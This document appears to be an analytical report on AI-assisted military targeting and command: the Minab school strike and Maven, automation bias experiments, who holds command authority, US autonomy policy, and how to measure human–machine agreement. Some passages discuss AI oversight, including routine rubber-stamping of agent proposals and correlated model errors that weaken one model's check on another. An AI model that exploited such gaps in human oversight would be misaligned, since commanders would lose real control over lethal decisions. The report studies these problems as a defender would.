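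In the latest account, from September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on the Maven Smart System contributed to the attack on an Iranian primary school. ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays the detail that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

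Both could be accurate, since the staff may have believed that Maven performed a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. None of the reports establishes what the contract, the manual and the training said about this check.

The misunderstanding matters because a missing warning is evidence that an entry is sound only if the system would have flagged a bad one. Suppose 5 per cent of the old entries on a target list are wrong because the sites have changed use. If the software flags nine out of ten of these and never flags a sound entry, an unflagged entry has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the software doesn't check at all, the chance remains 5 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, but a list of 1,000 unflagged entries would contain about five bad targets in the first case and fifty in the second.

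Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. The headline of *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* names Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but the article's summary says only that overuse of it contributed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) calls AI's part in the strike unclear, but also says that the school had been added to an "AI-generated target list", a stronger claim than the officials quoted in March made. Planners could use Maven to turn database entries into target lists. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites an official who said that an entry might not be reviewed again until someone considered a strike. Even a tool that only sorted and ranked entries could have made an old one look like a new recommendation.

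The September report is broadly consistent with the March one. People failed to update the record, and staff assumed that software would catch the failure. Officials were right to call this human error, but that description leaves out the second mistake, which was a false belief about the software.

The investigation report appears to remain unpublished, so any account of what staff expected from Maven is provisional. The investigating officer submitted the report in April, and Central Command was still holding it in July, when the senators demanded the full text and an unclassified version. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews and that nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay reflected failures going back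 years. In September, Bloomberg was still relying on officials to describe the findings.

### Sorting the four cases

The incidents differ in whether the machine was right and in what people did about it.

| The machine | The people | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Ignored it | *Vincennes* |
| Wrong | Followed it | Patriot batteries |
| Wrong | Overruled it | Soviet early warning |
| Silent | Assumed it had checked | Minab |

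Two of the cases fit the table imperfectly. Aegis reported the airliner's altitude and code correctly but did not determine whether it was an airliner. Minab belongs in the last row only for Maven. If CNN's sources are correct, the databases produced a warning and commanders ignored it, so the strike also belongs in the first row. A single decision can involve several machines, so a question about "the machine's reading" may need to specify which machine.

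The cases also point to conflicting remedies. A natural lesson from the *Vincennes* would have been that crews should trust their instruments over their impressions, but the Patriot crews did trust their system, and three airmen died. Petrov was right to distrust his system, but an officer with the same habit could dismiss a real attack. Advice to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would not have helped the staff at Minab, who were mistaken about what it did. In each case people needed a way to check the reading in front of them, such as a visible altitude trend, a link to headquarters, a second sensor or a recent photograph, but only Petrov had such a check.

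These four cases are famous because people died or a nuclear war seemed possible, so nobody can use them to estimate how often each kind of failure happens. When an operator and a system disagree and the operator quietly turns out to be right, or they agree and are both right, there is usually no inquiry and often no record. To learn whether operators should defer to a system, researchers would need to know how often each side is right when they disagree. The people were wrong on the *Vincennes* and right in the Soviet bunker, which is consistent with almost any rate.

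The sample is skewed in other ways too. Three of the cases are American, partly because American inquiries and newspapers expose such incidents. The three older systems followed rules written by engineers rather than learning from data. At Minab, where newer AI was at least present, the known failure was an old database entry. The incidents show that all four patterns can occur, but not which will be common as armed forces delegate more interpretation to learned models and agents.

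## Whether divergent interpretation breaks command authority

Some writers think that undetected divergence causes mistakes and also leaves the commander approving orders without really deciding anything. Whether they are right depends a lot on what "authority" means, because people use the word in at least four ways.

### Four kinds of authority

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who, at 2:47 in the morning, receives a recommendation to strike a target from software supplied by a coalition partner. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The system reports a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise.

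Legal authority is the right to give the order. The commander has it, and nothing on the screen can take it away.

Practical control is the power to affect what happens. The commander has some, because refusing would stop the strike, but ninety seconds is too short to find a better target or send a drone for another look.

Interpretive authority is the right to say what a situation means and have others act on it. The commander formally holds this authority too, but the partner's staff and software have already determined what the target is, and the commander has almost no basis for forming a different view.

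Accountability, the duty to answer for the result, falls on the commander. Under Australian law, the commander answers for a recommendation that they neither built nor reviewed and can't fully audit.

The four can also separate in other ways. A staff officer with no legal authority may have considerable interpretive authority because the general trusts them, and a defence minister may have to answer for a strike over which they had no practical control.

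Command authority combines the legal right to direct forces with the practical power to put those directions into effect. A wrong label on a screen doesn't affect the legal right, so an argument that divergent interpretation breaks command authority has to be about control and interpretation.

### The argument and its supporters

The argument has four steps:

1. A decision is the commander's own only if it rests on a reading that the commander could examine and endorse.
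2. AI now supplies much of that reading.
3. Where the AI's reading differs from the one the commander would have reached, the difference often goes undetected.
4. In those cases the commander authorises what someone or something else has in effect decided.

This version is tidier than anything its supporters have written, but each of them defends part of it.

The boldest argument comes from a commentator who writes a newsletter as genxtechwriter. The newsletter's *Authority Compression* argues that authority used to lie in the gap between sensing and deciding, where analysts disagreed and commanders had to work out what conflicting reports meant. When software senses, interprets and recommends in one step, it argues, that gap closes and authority moves into the model, leaving the person who approves the output in the loop but not in control. Another piece, *Interpretation as Command Risk*,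 adds that interpretation is a command function, though no doctrine recognises it as one. Neither piece contains data, so the argument is best treated as a hypothesis.

Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, are more careful. They write that when software only analyses data and makes recommendations, people still decide. As it takes over filtering and ranking, people keep the formal authority but become supervisors. With even more autonomy, human influence moves to those who design and authorise the system, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible for what it does. They also warn that if a commander learns about the effects of a strike through the same system that recommended it, the operation may look successful because the system's account is consistent with itself. They describe the effects on human thinking as measurable but report no measurements.

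Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that relying on software for many years could keep officers from developing their own judgement. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that good commanders have a *coup d'œil*, an ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. Officers develop it by making their own judgements, so one who has deferred to software for fifteen years may never acquire it, and would then have no independent reading that could differ from the software's. This worry would remain even if every recommendation were correct. It is also hard to test, because a proper study would have to follow officers for much of their careers. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that forces using similar models will tend to miss the same things, and that designers build political choices into software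 where commanders can't see them.

Campaigners and academics have made a similar argument to Congress. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for its hearing on 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from the armed forces. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

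### What commanders have always borrowed

Requiring that a commander be able to examine the interpretation behind a decision seems too strict at first. No general surveys the ground behind every map or interviews every prisoner. If a decision belonged to a commander only when the commander had done the interpreting, senior officers would not have made their own decisions for centuries.

The demand is more reasonable if it means that the commander could ask about an interpretation and get a useful answer. An intelligence officer who reports that a bridge will hold tanks can explain who measured it and how sure they are, and the commander can overrule or replace an officer whose answers turn out badly. A map can't answer questions, but it stays the same, so an army learns where it is wrong. Software may offer neither advantage, because a language model's explanation may not match whatever produced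 its recommendation, and an update can replace familiar errors with new ones.

The difference between machines and human staff is still one of degree. Staff officers sometimes tell generals what they want to hear, and a general rarely finds out what a junior analyst left out of a summary. Machine interpretation is also not new. NORAD's velocity gates interpreted radar data when they filtered out slow objects, although genxtechwriter claims that radar and satellites widened what commanders could see without interpreting it for them.

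It is harder to say how much of a commander's reading now comes from AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research on the US 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System to find targets. With twenty people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Many of those 2,000 presumably did routine work, but some compared reports and could tell a superior that something looked wrong. A staff of twenty has fewer people who might notice a divergence.

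Those figures measure speed and staffing, though. No one seems to have published a measurement of what share of a commander's interpretation comes from software, in the United States or anywhere else. At Minab, the false interpretation came from an old record that people had failed to update. AI appears to supply a growing part of the interpretation in American headquarters, and "much" is plausible for those that rely on Maven.

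### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows a bad recommendation, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem because no alert appeared.

In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students did a simple simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges while keeping on course. Some had a computer aid that flagged problems and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3 per cent of the same problems. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

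The errors of omission are the closest laboratory match for undetected divergence. The gauges showed a problem, the aid in effect reported that there was none, and the students didn't check the gauges. If they had, almost all of them would have disagreed with the aid.

People can also see the data and lose track of what it means. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, ranging from none to full automation, and then made the system fail. After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They had perceived the basic data about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant.

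Richard and colleagues draw on this experiment and later ones to describe how people who monitor a system instead of doing the task notice failures late, and then need time to work out what is going on before they can step in. The commander with ninety seconds has very little time to do this. In studies where one person supervises several vehicles or robots, the time available is consistently among the best predictors of whether that person takes over successfully, and often matters more than experience.

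Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested eighteen people on a task closer to command, a targeting simulation in which they chose friendly units to engage enemy targets. The automation was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, its mistakes did more harm when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. At 60 per cent, both kinds of help led people into errors.

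More reliable automation can therefore be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half of the mistakes, so 5 per cent of its recommendations are uncaught mistakes. An improved version is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but its users have relaxed and catch one mistake in ten, so 1.8 per cent of its recommendations are uncaught mistakes. The upgrade was worth having because the force makes fewer mistakes, but its people now provide almost no check on the system.

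Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. The 65 per cent in the flying experiment falls inside that range. But the rate depends heavily on the task, the stakes and the quality of the aid, so no single range can describe commanders in general. In addition, most participants in these experiments were civilians, many of them students, and their mistakes didn't hurt anyone.

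### West Point cadets

Newer research with future officers suggests that the danger may be smaller than the older experiments imply.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

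In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than this group, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers had seen reasons to expect either result. Officers learn to value speed and may not know enough about AI to understand how it fails, but West Point teaches every cadet something about AI, and cadets expect to use such systems when lives depend on them. Kahn and colleagues think the training probably helped but say they can't prove it.

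These findings call for the usual caution. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and they typically spent 12 minutes on a survey. The comparison group came from nine countries, while the cadets were training for one army. Cadets are also not yet commanders, who have a staff and many other problems to handle.

The most important feature of the experiment's design is that every participant identified the target before seeing the advice, so they could see at once whether the algorithm's reading differed from their own. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a divergence they have already detected. A commander who first sees a target already labelled has no earlier reading to compare with the label. The result is good evidence that young officers handle open disagreement with a machine sensibly, but much weaker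 evidence that they would notice a disagreement nobody had pointed out to them.

Kahn and colleagues also question the best-known example of automation bias in war, the early reports that Israeli officers approved recommendations from the Lavender system within seconds. They think these reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The Cove notes that the reporting relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and that the Israeli military rejected their figures and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the commanders did choose the level of uncertainty, they made the most important decision themselves, before Lavender recommended anyone, even if that decision was highly objectionable.

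Distrusting a machine can be as harmful as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output, although Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

### Who has decided

If a commander approves a strike because of the software's interpretation, without knowing that their own would have been different, did the software make the decision?

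Divergent interpretation does not break command authority in law. The order is still valid, subordinates must obey it if it is lawful, and the commander answers for it. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) supports this arrangement. Nichols learned mission command in the US military and now runs dozens of AI agents at home as a hobby, giving them a purpose and limits as a commander would. The agents hunt for underpriced computer hardware. Nichols reasons that an agent, unlike a person ordered into a position, does not become answerable for what it does there, so the commander must take responsibility for every authority and every risk.

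Nichols wants commanders to use each agent's record on particular tasks to learn what it can do, and these records are uneven. One Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but twice failed a task that takes ten seconds. A commander who knows the record and uses the agent anyway has made a decision, much like one who sends an inexperienced lieutenant.

This is a sensible rule about who should answer for the result. It doesn't give the commander any more insight into a particular reading, however, and owning a risk is different from understanding it. A judge who signs every warrant application unread still has the legal power to issue warrants and deserves the blame for a bad one. Most people would nonetheless say that the police are deciding whose house to search. (It also helps that the worst mistake available to Nichols's agents is probably an overpriced graphics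 card.)

Disagreement does not threaten a commander's authority when the commander knows about it. If an intelligence officer and the software interpret a tank column in opposite ways, a general who examines the reasons for both interpretations before choosing has made the decision more fully than one who received only one interpretation. Petrov's judgement in 1983 was so clearly his own because it contradicted the computers' output. The argument that divergence breaks command authority therefore applies only to undetected divergence, and some of that is also harmless because two interpretations can differ and still lead to the same order.

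The machine may also be right. In DARPA's RAID experiments, software located hidden enemies more accurately than human staffs did. If a system assesses the situation better than the commander, fewer people die by mistake when the commander follows it, and it would be wrong to prefer a worse decision just because a human made it.

Whether a decision is good is a separate question from whose decision it is. A commander who knows how accurate a system is in the present conditions, and chooses to follow it, has made a decision that covers the individual cases. Ships' captains do this when they let a defence system fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no person could react in time. The captain keeps command authority because he or she chose to rely on the system and can switch it off. It would be different if the captain had never considered whether to rely on the system, or had approved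 it for the open ocean and then sailed into a strait with heavy airliner traffic overhead.

The last step of the argument therefore holds only if the commander doesn't know that the system's interpretation differs from their own, the difference would have changed the order, and the commander hasn't knowingly chosen to rely on the system in conditions like these. In that case, the commander has lost interpretive authority and most of the practical control over the decision. They keep the legal right to command and remain accountable, which is rather unfair because they will have to defend a judgement they never made. This is a serious failure of command, but it affects one decision at a time, so it is narrower than the shift genxtechwriter claims, in which authority has moved into the model.

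### When approval becomes routine

Many such decisions in a row could shift authority from officers to the system. In Richard and colleagues' example, the agent that distributes units across a theatre proposes new assignments whenever a unit finishes a task, suffers losses or becomes available. The speed of the system, not the size of the staff, determines how many proposals each officer has to review. When the fighting gets worse, officers have more proposals to review and less time for each. They end up approving nearly all of them, and Richard and colleagues conclude that the system has then effectively taken over the authority to decide.

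A commander's power to refuse gives very little control if nobody ever has time to use it. A force could end up in this position without anyone choosing it, because every approval would be legal and most would probably be right.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a habit. As Richard and colleagues point out, the rate also rises when the system improves. Suppose 98 per cent of the proposals are good. A careful officer approves the good ones and rejects the rest, while a careless officer approves everything. Over 50 proposals, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of them are good, in which case the two officers leave identical records. Even over 200 proposals, the careful officer would reject only about four.

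Both officers approved all 50 proposals, but only the careful one considered each before approving it. The two would have responded differently to a bad proposal. Richard and colleagues recommend recording every rejection and the reasons for it, which would show that an officer is paying attention. A record without rejections would remain ambiguous, because the officer may have stopped checking or may have had nothing to reject.

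Richard and colleagues leave testing human supervision to later research, but they argue that armed forces shouldn't treat human oversight as something a system either has or lacks. Oversight depends on whether the supervisor understands the situation, can predict what the system will do, has time to intervene and has a manageable number of things to watch. The same officer might meet all of these conditions in quiet periods but none during an offensive.

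### What US policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

The directive allows the department to develop and use autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Most kinds need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Annett and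 Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

The directive's scope matters more for interpretation than its wording about judgement. It applies only to weapon systems, including software that cues or prioritises targets as part of a weapon. It probably doesn't cover a headquarters tool that labels buildings and ranks them as targets before anyone has assigned a weapon, even though that tool may influence the decision more than the weapon's own software does.

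One clause requires designers of weapon systems to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. This comes close to the demand that a commander be able to examine an interpretation. For military AI more generally, the department's ethical principles call for personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, but don't specify how much understanding is appropriate or whether it must extend to a particular output at the moment of decision.

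American allies use similar language. According to The Cove, the British defence ministry wants human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". Australia wasn't one of them and hasn't adopted any of these phrases in its published doctrine. The phrases differ in tone more than in content, and the commander at 2:47 couldn't work out from any of them how much of the partner's reading to check before saying yes.

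The American rules may be about to change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that speeds up the military's adoption of AI and orders an update to the directive (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). It also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. The department had 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). That period ended in September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

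Congress might put part of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. It adds that people would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system would have to give them adequate monitoring data. The department would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central file of failures and near misses.

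Such records would help an investigator determine afterwards whose interpretation a strike was based on. They would be less useful to a commander with ninety seconds to decide, who needs the information before the strike. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these systems work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

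## Measuring agreement and deciding how much is wanted

A force that wants its people and software to interpret situations compatibly needs to measure how often they do. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which they agree, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose an operator and a system each label the same 200 tracks as hostile or not hostile. Each calls 20 of them hostile, but only 10 tracks are on both lists. They also agree that 170 tracks are not hostile, so they agree on 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent.

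Chance alone would produce most of this agreement. If each operator had picked 20 tracks at random, both would call a given track hostile 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and not hostile 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82 per cent of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic in psychology and medicine, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

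Kappa here is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. A simpler check is to look only at the 30 tracks that either party called hostile. The two parties agree on 10 of these, or a third. A commander would probably rather know that figure than the 90 per cent, because these are the tracks somebody might shoot at.

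Kappa becomes unstable when hostile tracks are very rare. Suppose each party calls only two of the 200 tracks hostile. If they pick different tracks, they agree on 98 per cent of the tracks and kappa is about −0.01. If they share one track, agreement is 99 per cent and kappa rises to 0.49. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes this problem in a study that compared AI judges with people at checking whether coding agents had broken rules. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but slightly below zero for two kinds that rarely occurred, although its raw agreement with people was high.

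The result also depends on how testers treat near misses. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when every mismatch counted equally and 0.74 when wider gaps counted more. Changing one rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13. The paper gives the raw counts beside kappa, which is sensible when there are few cases.

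A headquarters could calculate kappa during an operation because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. For the same reason, two parties who make identical mistakes get a perfect score.

### Failing on the same cases

Error consistency measures whether two readers fail on the same cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with people. It uses the kappa formula, but counts a match when both readers are right or both are wrong, whatever labels they gave. Testers must therefore know the correct answers, which restricts it to exercises and past cases.

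If the operator and the system each misread 20 of the 200 tracks, as in the earlier example, and 10 of those tracks are the same for both, error consistency is 0.44. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when two readers are equally accurate, it is as if one copied 44 per cent of the other's answers and judged the rest independently.

In 2020, Geirhos's team found that classifiers and people failed on the same images only slightly more often than chance would predict. Some newer models are closer to people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with people in their errors as the people were with one another. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested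 20 models on questions about images. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus, while a person reached up to 0.63 with the other participants. When people saw the images only briefly, their agreement with one another fell below 0.4. An agreement score for an operator and a system is therefore hard to interpret without the score for two operators working under the same time pressure.

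The difficulty of the test also matters, because almost nobody makes mistakes on clear images, which leaves few errors to compare. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy. On the most distorted images people were guessing, and their errors had little in common even with other people's. A useful test for air defence would concentrate on tracks that sometimes fool trained operators but don't reduce them to guessing.

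The maximum possible error consistency is lower when one reader is much more accurate than the other. If the operator is right 90 per cent of the time and the system 60 per cent, the score can't exceed about 0.29, even if the system fails on every track the operator gets wrong. The score is also imprecise. Klein and colleagues calculate that its margin of uncertainty is still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, so a test on 200 tracks couldn't reliably distinguish 0.44 from 0.5.

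Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, even if the operator takes an airliner for a fighter and the system takes it for a missile. The measure also ignores confidence. Two systems that put the probability of "hostile" at 49 and 51 per cent can count as opposed, while two at 51 and 99 per cent count as the same. Goel and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities each model gives to every option. This suits pairs of models better than a model and a person, since people rarely give a probability for every label.

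### Freezing the exercise

A reading covers both what is there and what it is doing, but labels mostly record only the first. The best-tested way to examine people's readings is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed. Testers stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the displays and ask the participants where the boats are, what they are doing and where they will be in two minutes. They then compare the answers with those of experts who know the full situation.

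Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 earlier reviews and suggested SAGAT as current best practice. One of those reviews found that SAGAT detected a theoretically predicted difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, puts a rival technique, which asks questions while the task continues, at only 64 per cent. Endsley has an obvious stake in the result. Little good evidence exists on whether SAGAT gives the same score when repeated, and reviewers disagree about whether its freezes disturb participants.

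Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier, but Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between the leading self-rating scale and question-based measures. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. This is another reason to discount the high self-ratings of the commanders in the 2004 Fort Knox simulation, who disagreed about the main threats.

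SAGAT compares a person's answers with the truth, but testers can also compare two people's answers with each other. A measure of shared awareness based on SAGAT scores has predicted how well teams perform. The same approach could work for an operator and a system. Testers would question the operator during the freeze and take the system's answers from its logs for the same moment. Some questions would have no answer in the logs. A classifier that labels boats, for example, may have no representation of what the boats are doing, so there would be no machine interpretation of their activity for the operator to share.

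The measures cover different parts of the four levels of shared interpretation (data, picture, meaning and implication for action).

| Measure | Needs correct answers? | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | No | Picture, if applied to labels; action, if applied to recommendations |
| Error consistency | Yes | Whether agreement about the picture is likely to extend to new cases |
| Freeze and question | Only to score accuracy | Picture and meaning |

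Testing the first level requires checking what data each party received. The measures test the understanding of orders only if testers write questions about those orders.

### When the system disagrees with itself

Relying on a single score also assumes that the system would give the same answers again. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which language models acting as judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at a temperature setting of 0, but as little as 70 per cent of the time at 1.

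Variation between a system's runs limits how well it can agree with anyone. Suppose it calls a track hostile in 82 per cent of runs. Two runs then match about 70 per cent of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), and an operator who always calls the track hostile matches the system 82 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no answers, that is the highest average agreement a consistent operator can have with a system whose runs match only 70 per cent of the time. A kappa calculated from one run could be well above or below the typical value.

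Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but the wording of a prompt still affects the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the effect of wording could be larger than this variation in most of the models they tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) runs each scenario repeatedly and shuffles the possible answers. Testers of a command system could likewise run several wordings of each order repeatedly and report the range of scores.

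Repetition doesn't remove bias, however. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that language models grading essays were very consistent, but that each was biased in its own direction. Averaging more runs made the scores more precise without correcting the bias.

### What a second reading is worth

A second reading is useful only when it can be right where the first is wrong, so a higher agreement score is not necessarily an improvement. If two readers each misread 10 per cent of tracks, how often they both misread the same track depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

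The probability that both readers are wrong follows from the idea of copied answers. Let *p* be the error rate and *r* the correlation. With probability *r*, the second reader copies the first, and both are then wrong with probability *p*. Otherwise the second reader judges independently, and both are wrong with probability *p*². The total is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*², which rearranges to *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

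| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the first reader's errors that the second gets right | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The two readers are equally accurate in every row, but in the last row the second reading is worthless.

The best recent evidence on real error correlations comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which 416 people and several AI models judged thousands of items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies. Panels of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 per cent. The panels and Sonnet were wrong together on 22 per cent of items, compared with about 13 per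 cent if their errors had been independent. People were therefore a better check on a model than another model was, but their errors were still far from independent of the model's.

Checking one model's answer against a second model's may add very little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. This may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A headquarters that asks a second model to confirm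 the first therefore has less reason to be reassured by a match than by a colleague's agreement.

People and models don't always differ much either. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.96 between human and model errors on one set of forecasts and 0.22 on another. The first figure probably overstates how alike their reasoning was, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also show that a person who doesn't know how good a model is can always improve on their own judgement by using it cautiously enough, provided the errors are negatively correlated and the model is at least somewhat informative. If the errors are positively correlated, there may be no such guarantee unless the person's own estimates are fairly poor.

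### How training for agreement can backfire

Suppose the force in the first example decides that a kappa of 0.44 is too low and retrains the system on the operator's past labels until the two agree on every track. Suppose also that before retraining, the operator and the system each misread 20 of the 200 tracks, and 10 of those tracks were the same. The other 20 errors, 10 from each, appeared as disagreements that someone could investigate. After retraining, the system misreads the same 20 tracks as the operator. Kappa is now 1, but neither is more accurate, and none of their errors shows up as a disagreement.

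Training the operator to follow the system would have the same effect, and showing the operator its answers may have part of that effect. In part of their study, Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from a model, in random order and without confidence scores. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, people's accuracy was 20.6 per cent with this help and 36.7 per cent without it. Their overall accuracy hardly differed, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. The raters were online workers, and the researchers don't treat the comparison as proof that the help caused the difference. But the result fits older experiments on automation bias, and the lower accuracy was on the kind of items where a human check is supposed to be useful.

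### What should match and what should stay independent

The operator and the system should interpret orders, categories and limits the same way. If the operator uses "hostile" for anything that might attack and the system uses it for anything with a military radar signature, many of their disagreements will be about the word and will give the commander no information about the aircraft. Humr and colleagues note that differences in shared meanings lead to contradictory interpretations of battlefield information. There is also no benefit in a system having its own view of where a no-fire zone ends or which unit has priority, because the commander has settled those questions and a different answer is a mistake.

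Assessing the evidence is different because nobody knows the answer yet. A separate judgement can expose an error about whether a track is an airliner or whether two boats are attacking. The two readers should use the same definition of "hostile" but judge separately whether a track meets it.

Two readers can compare interpretations of a report only if both have received it, but if both rely on one radar, a fault in it will mislead both. A second reader with a different sensor offers a better check. Such a check could have helped the Patriot crews in 2003. Similarly, a false intelligence warning given to both the operator and the software pushes both towards "hostile". It would be safer to keep the warning out of one assessment and count it only once, when the commander combines the two assessments.

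*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) notes, in its discussion of team awareness, that how much people need to share also depends on how closely their work is connected. The operators of two aircraft crossing the same airspace need the same picture at the same moment, but an analyst checking a target the day before a strike can disagree with the software for an hour without causing a problem.

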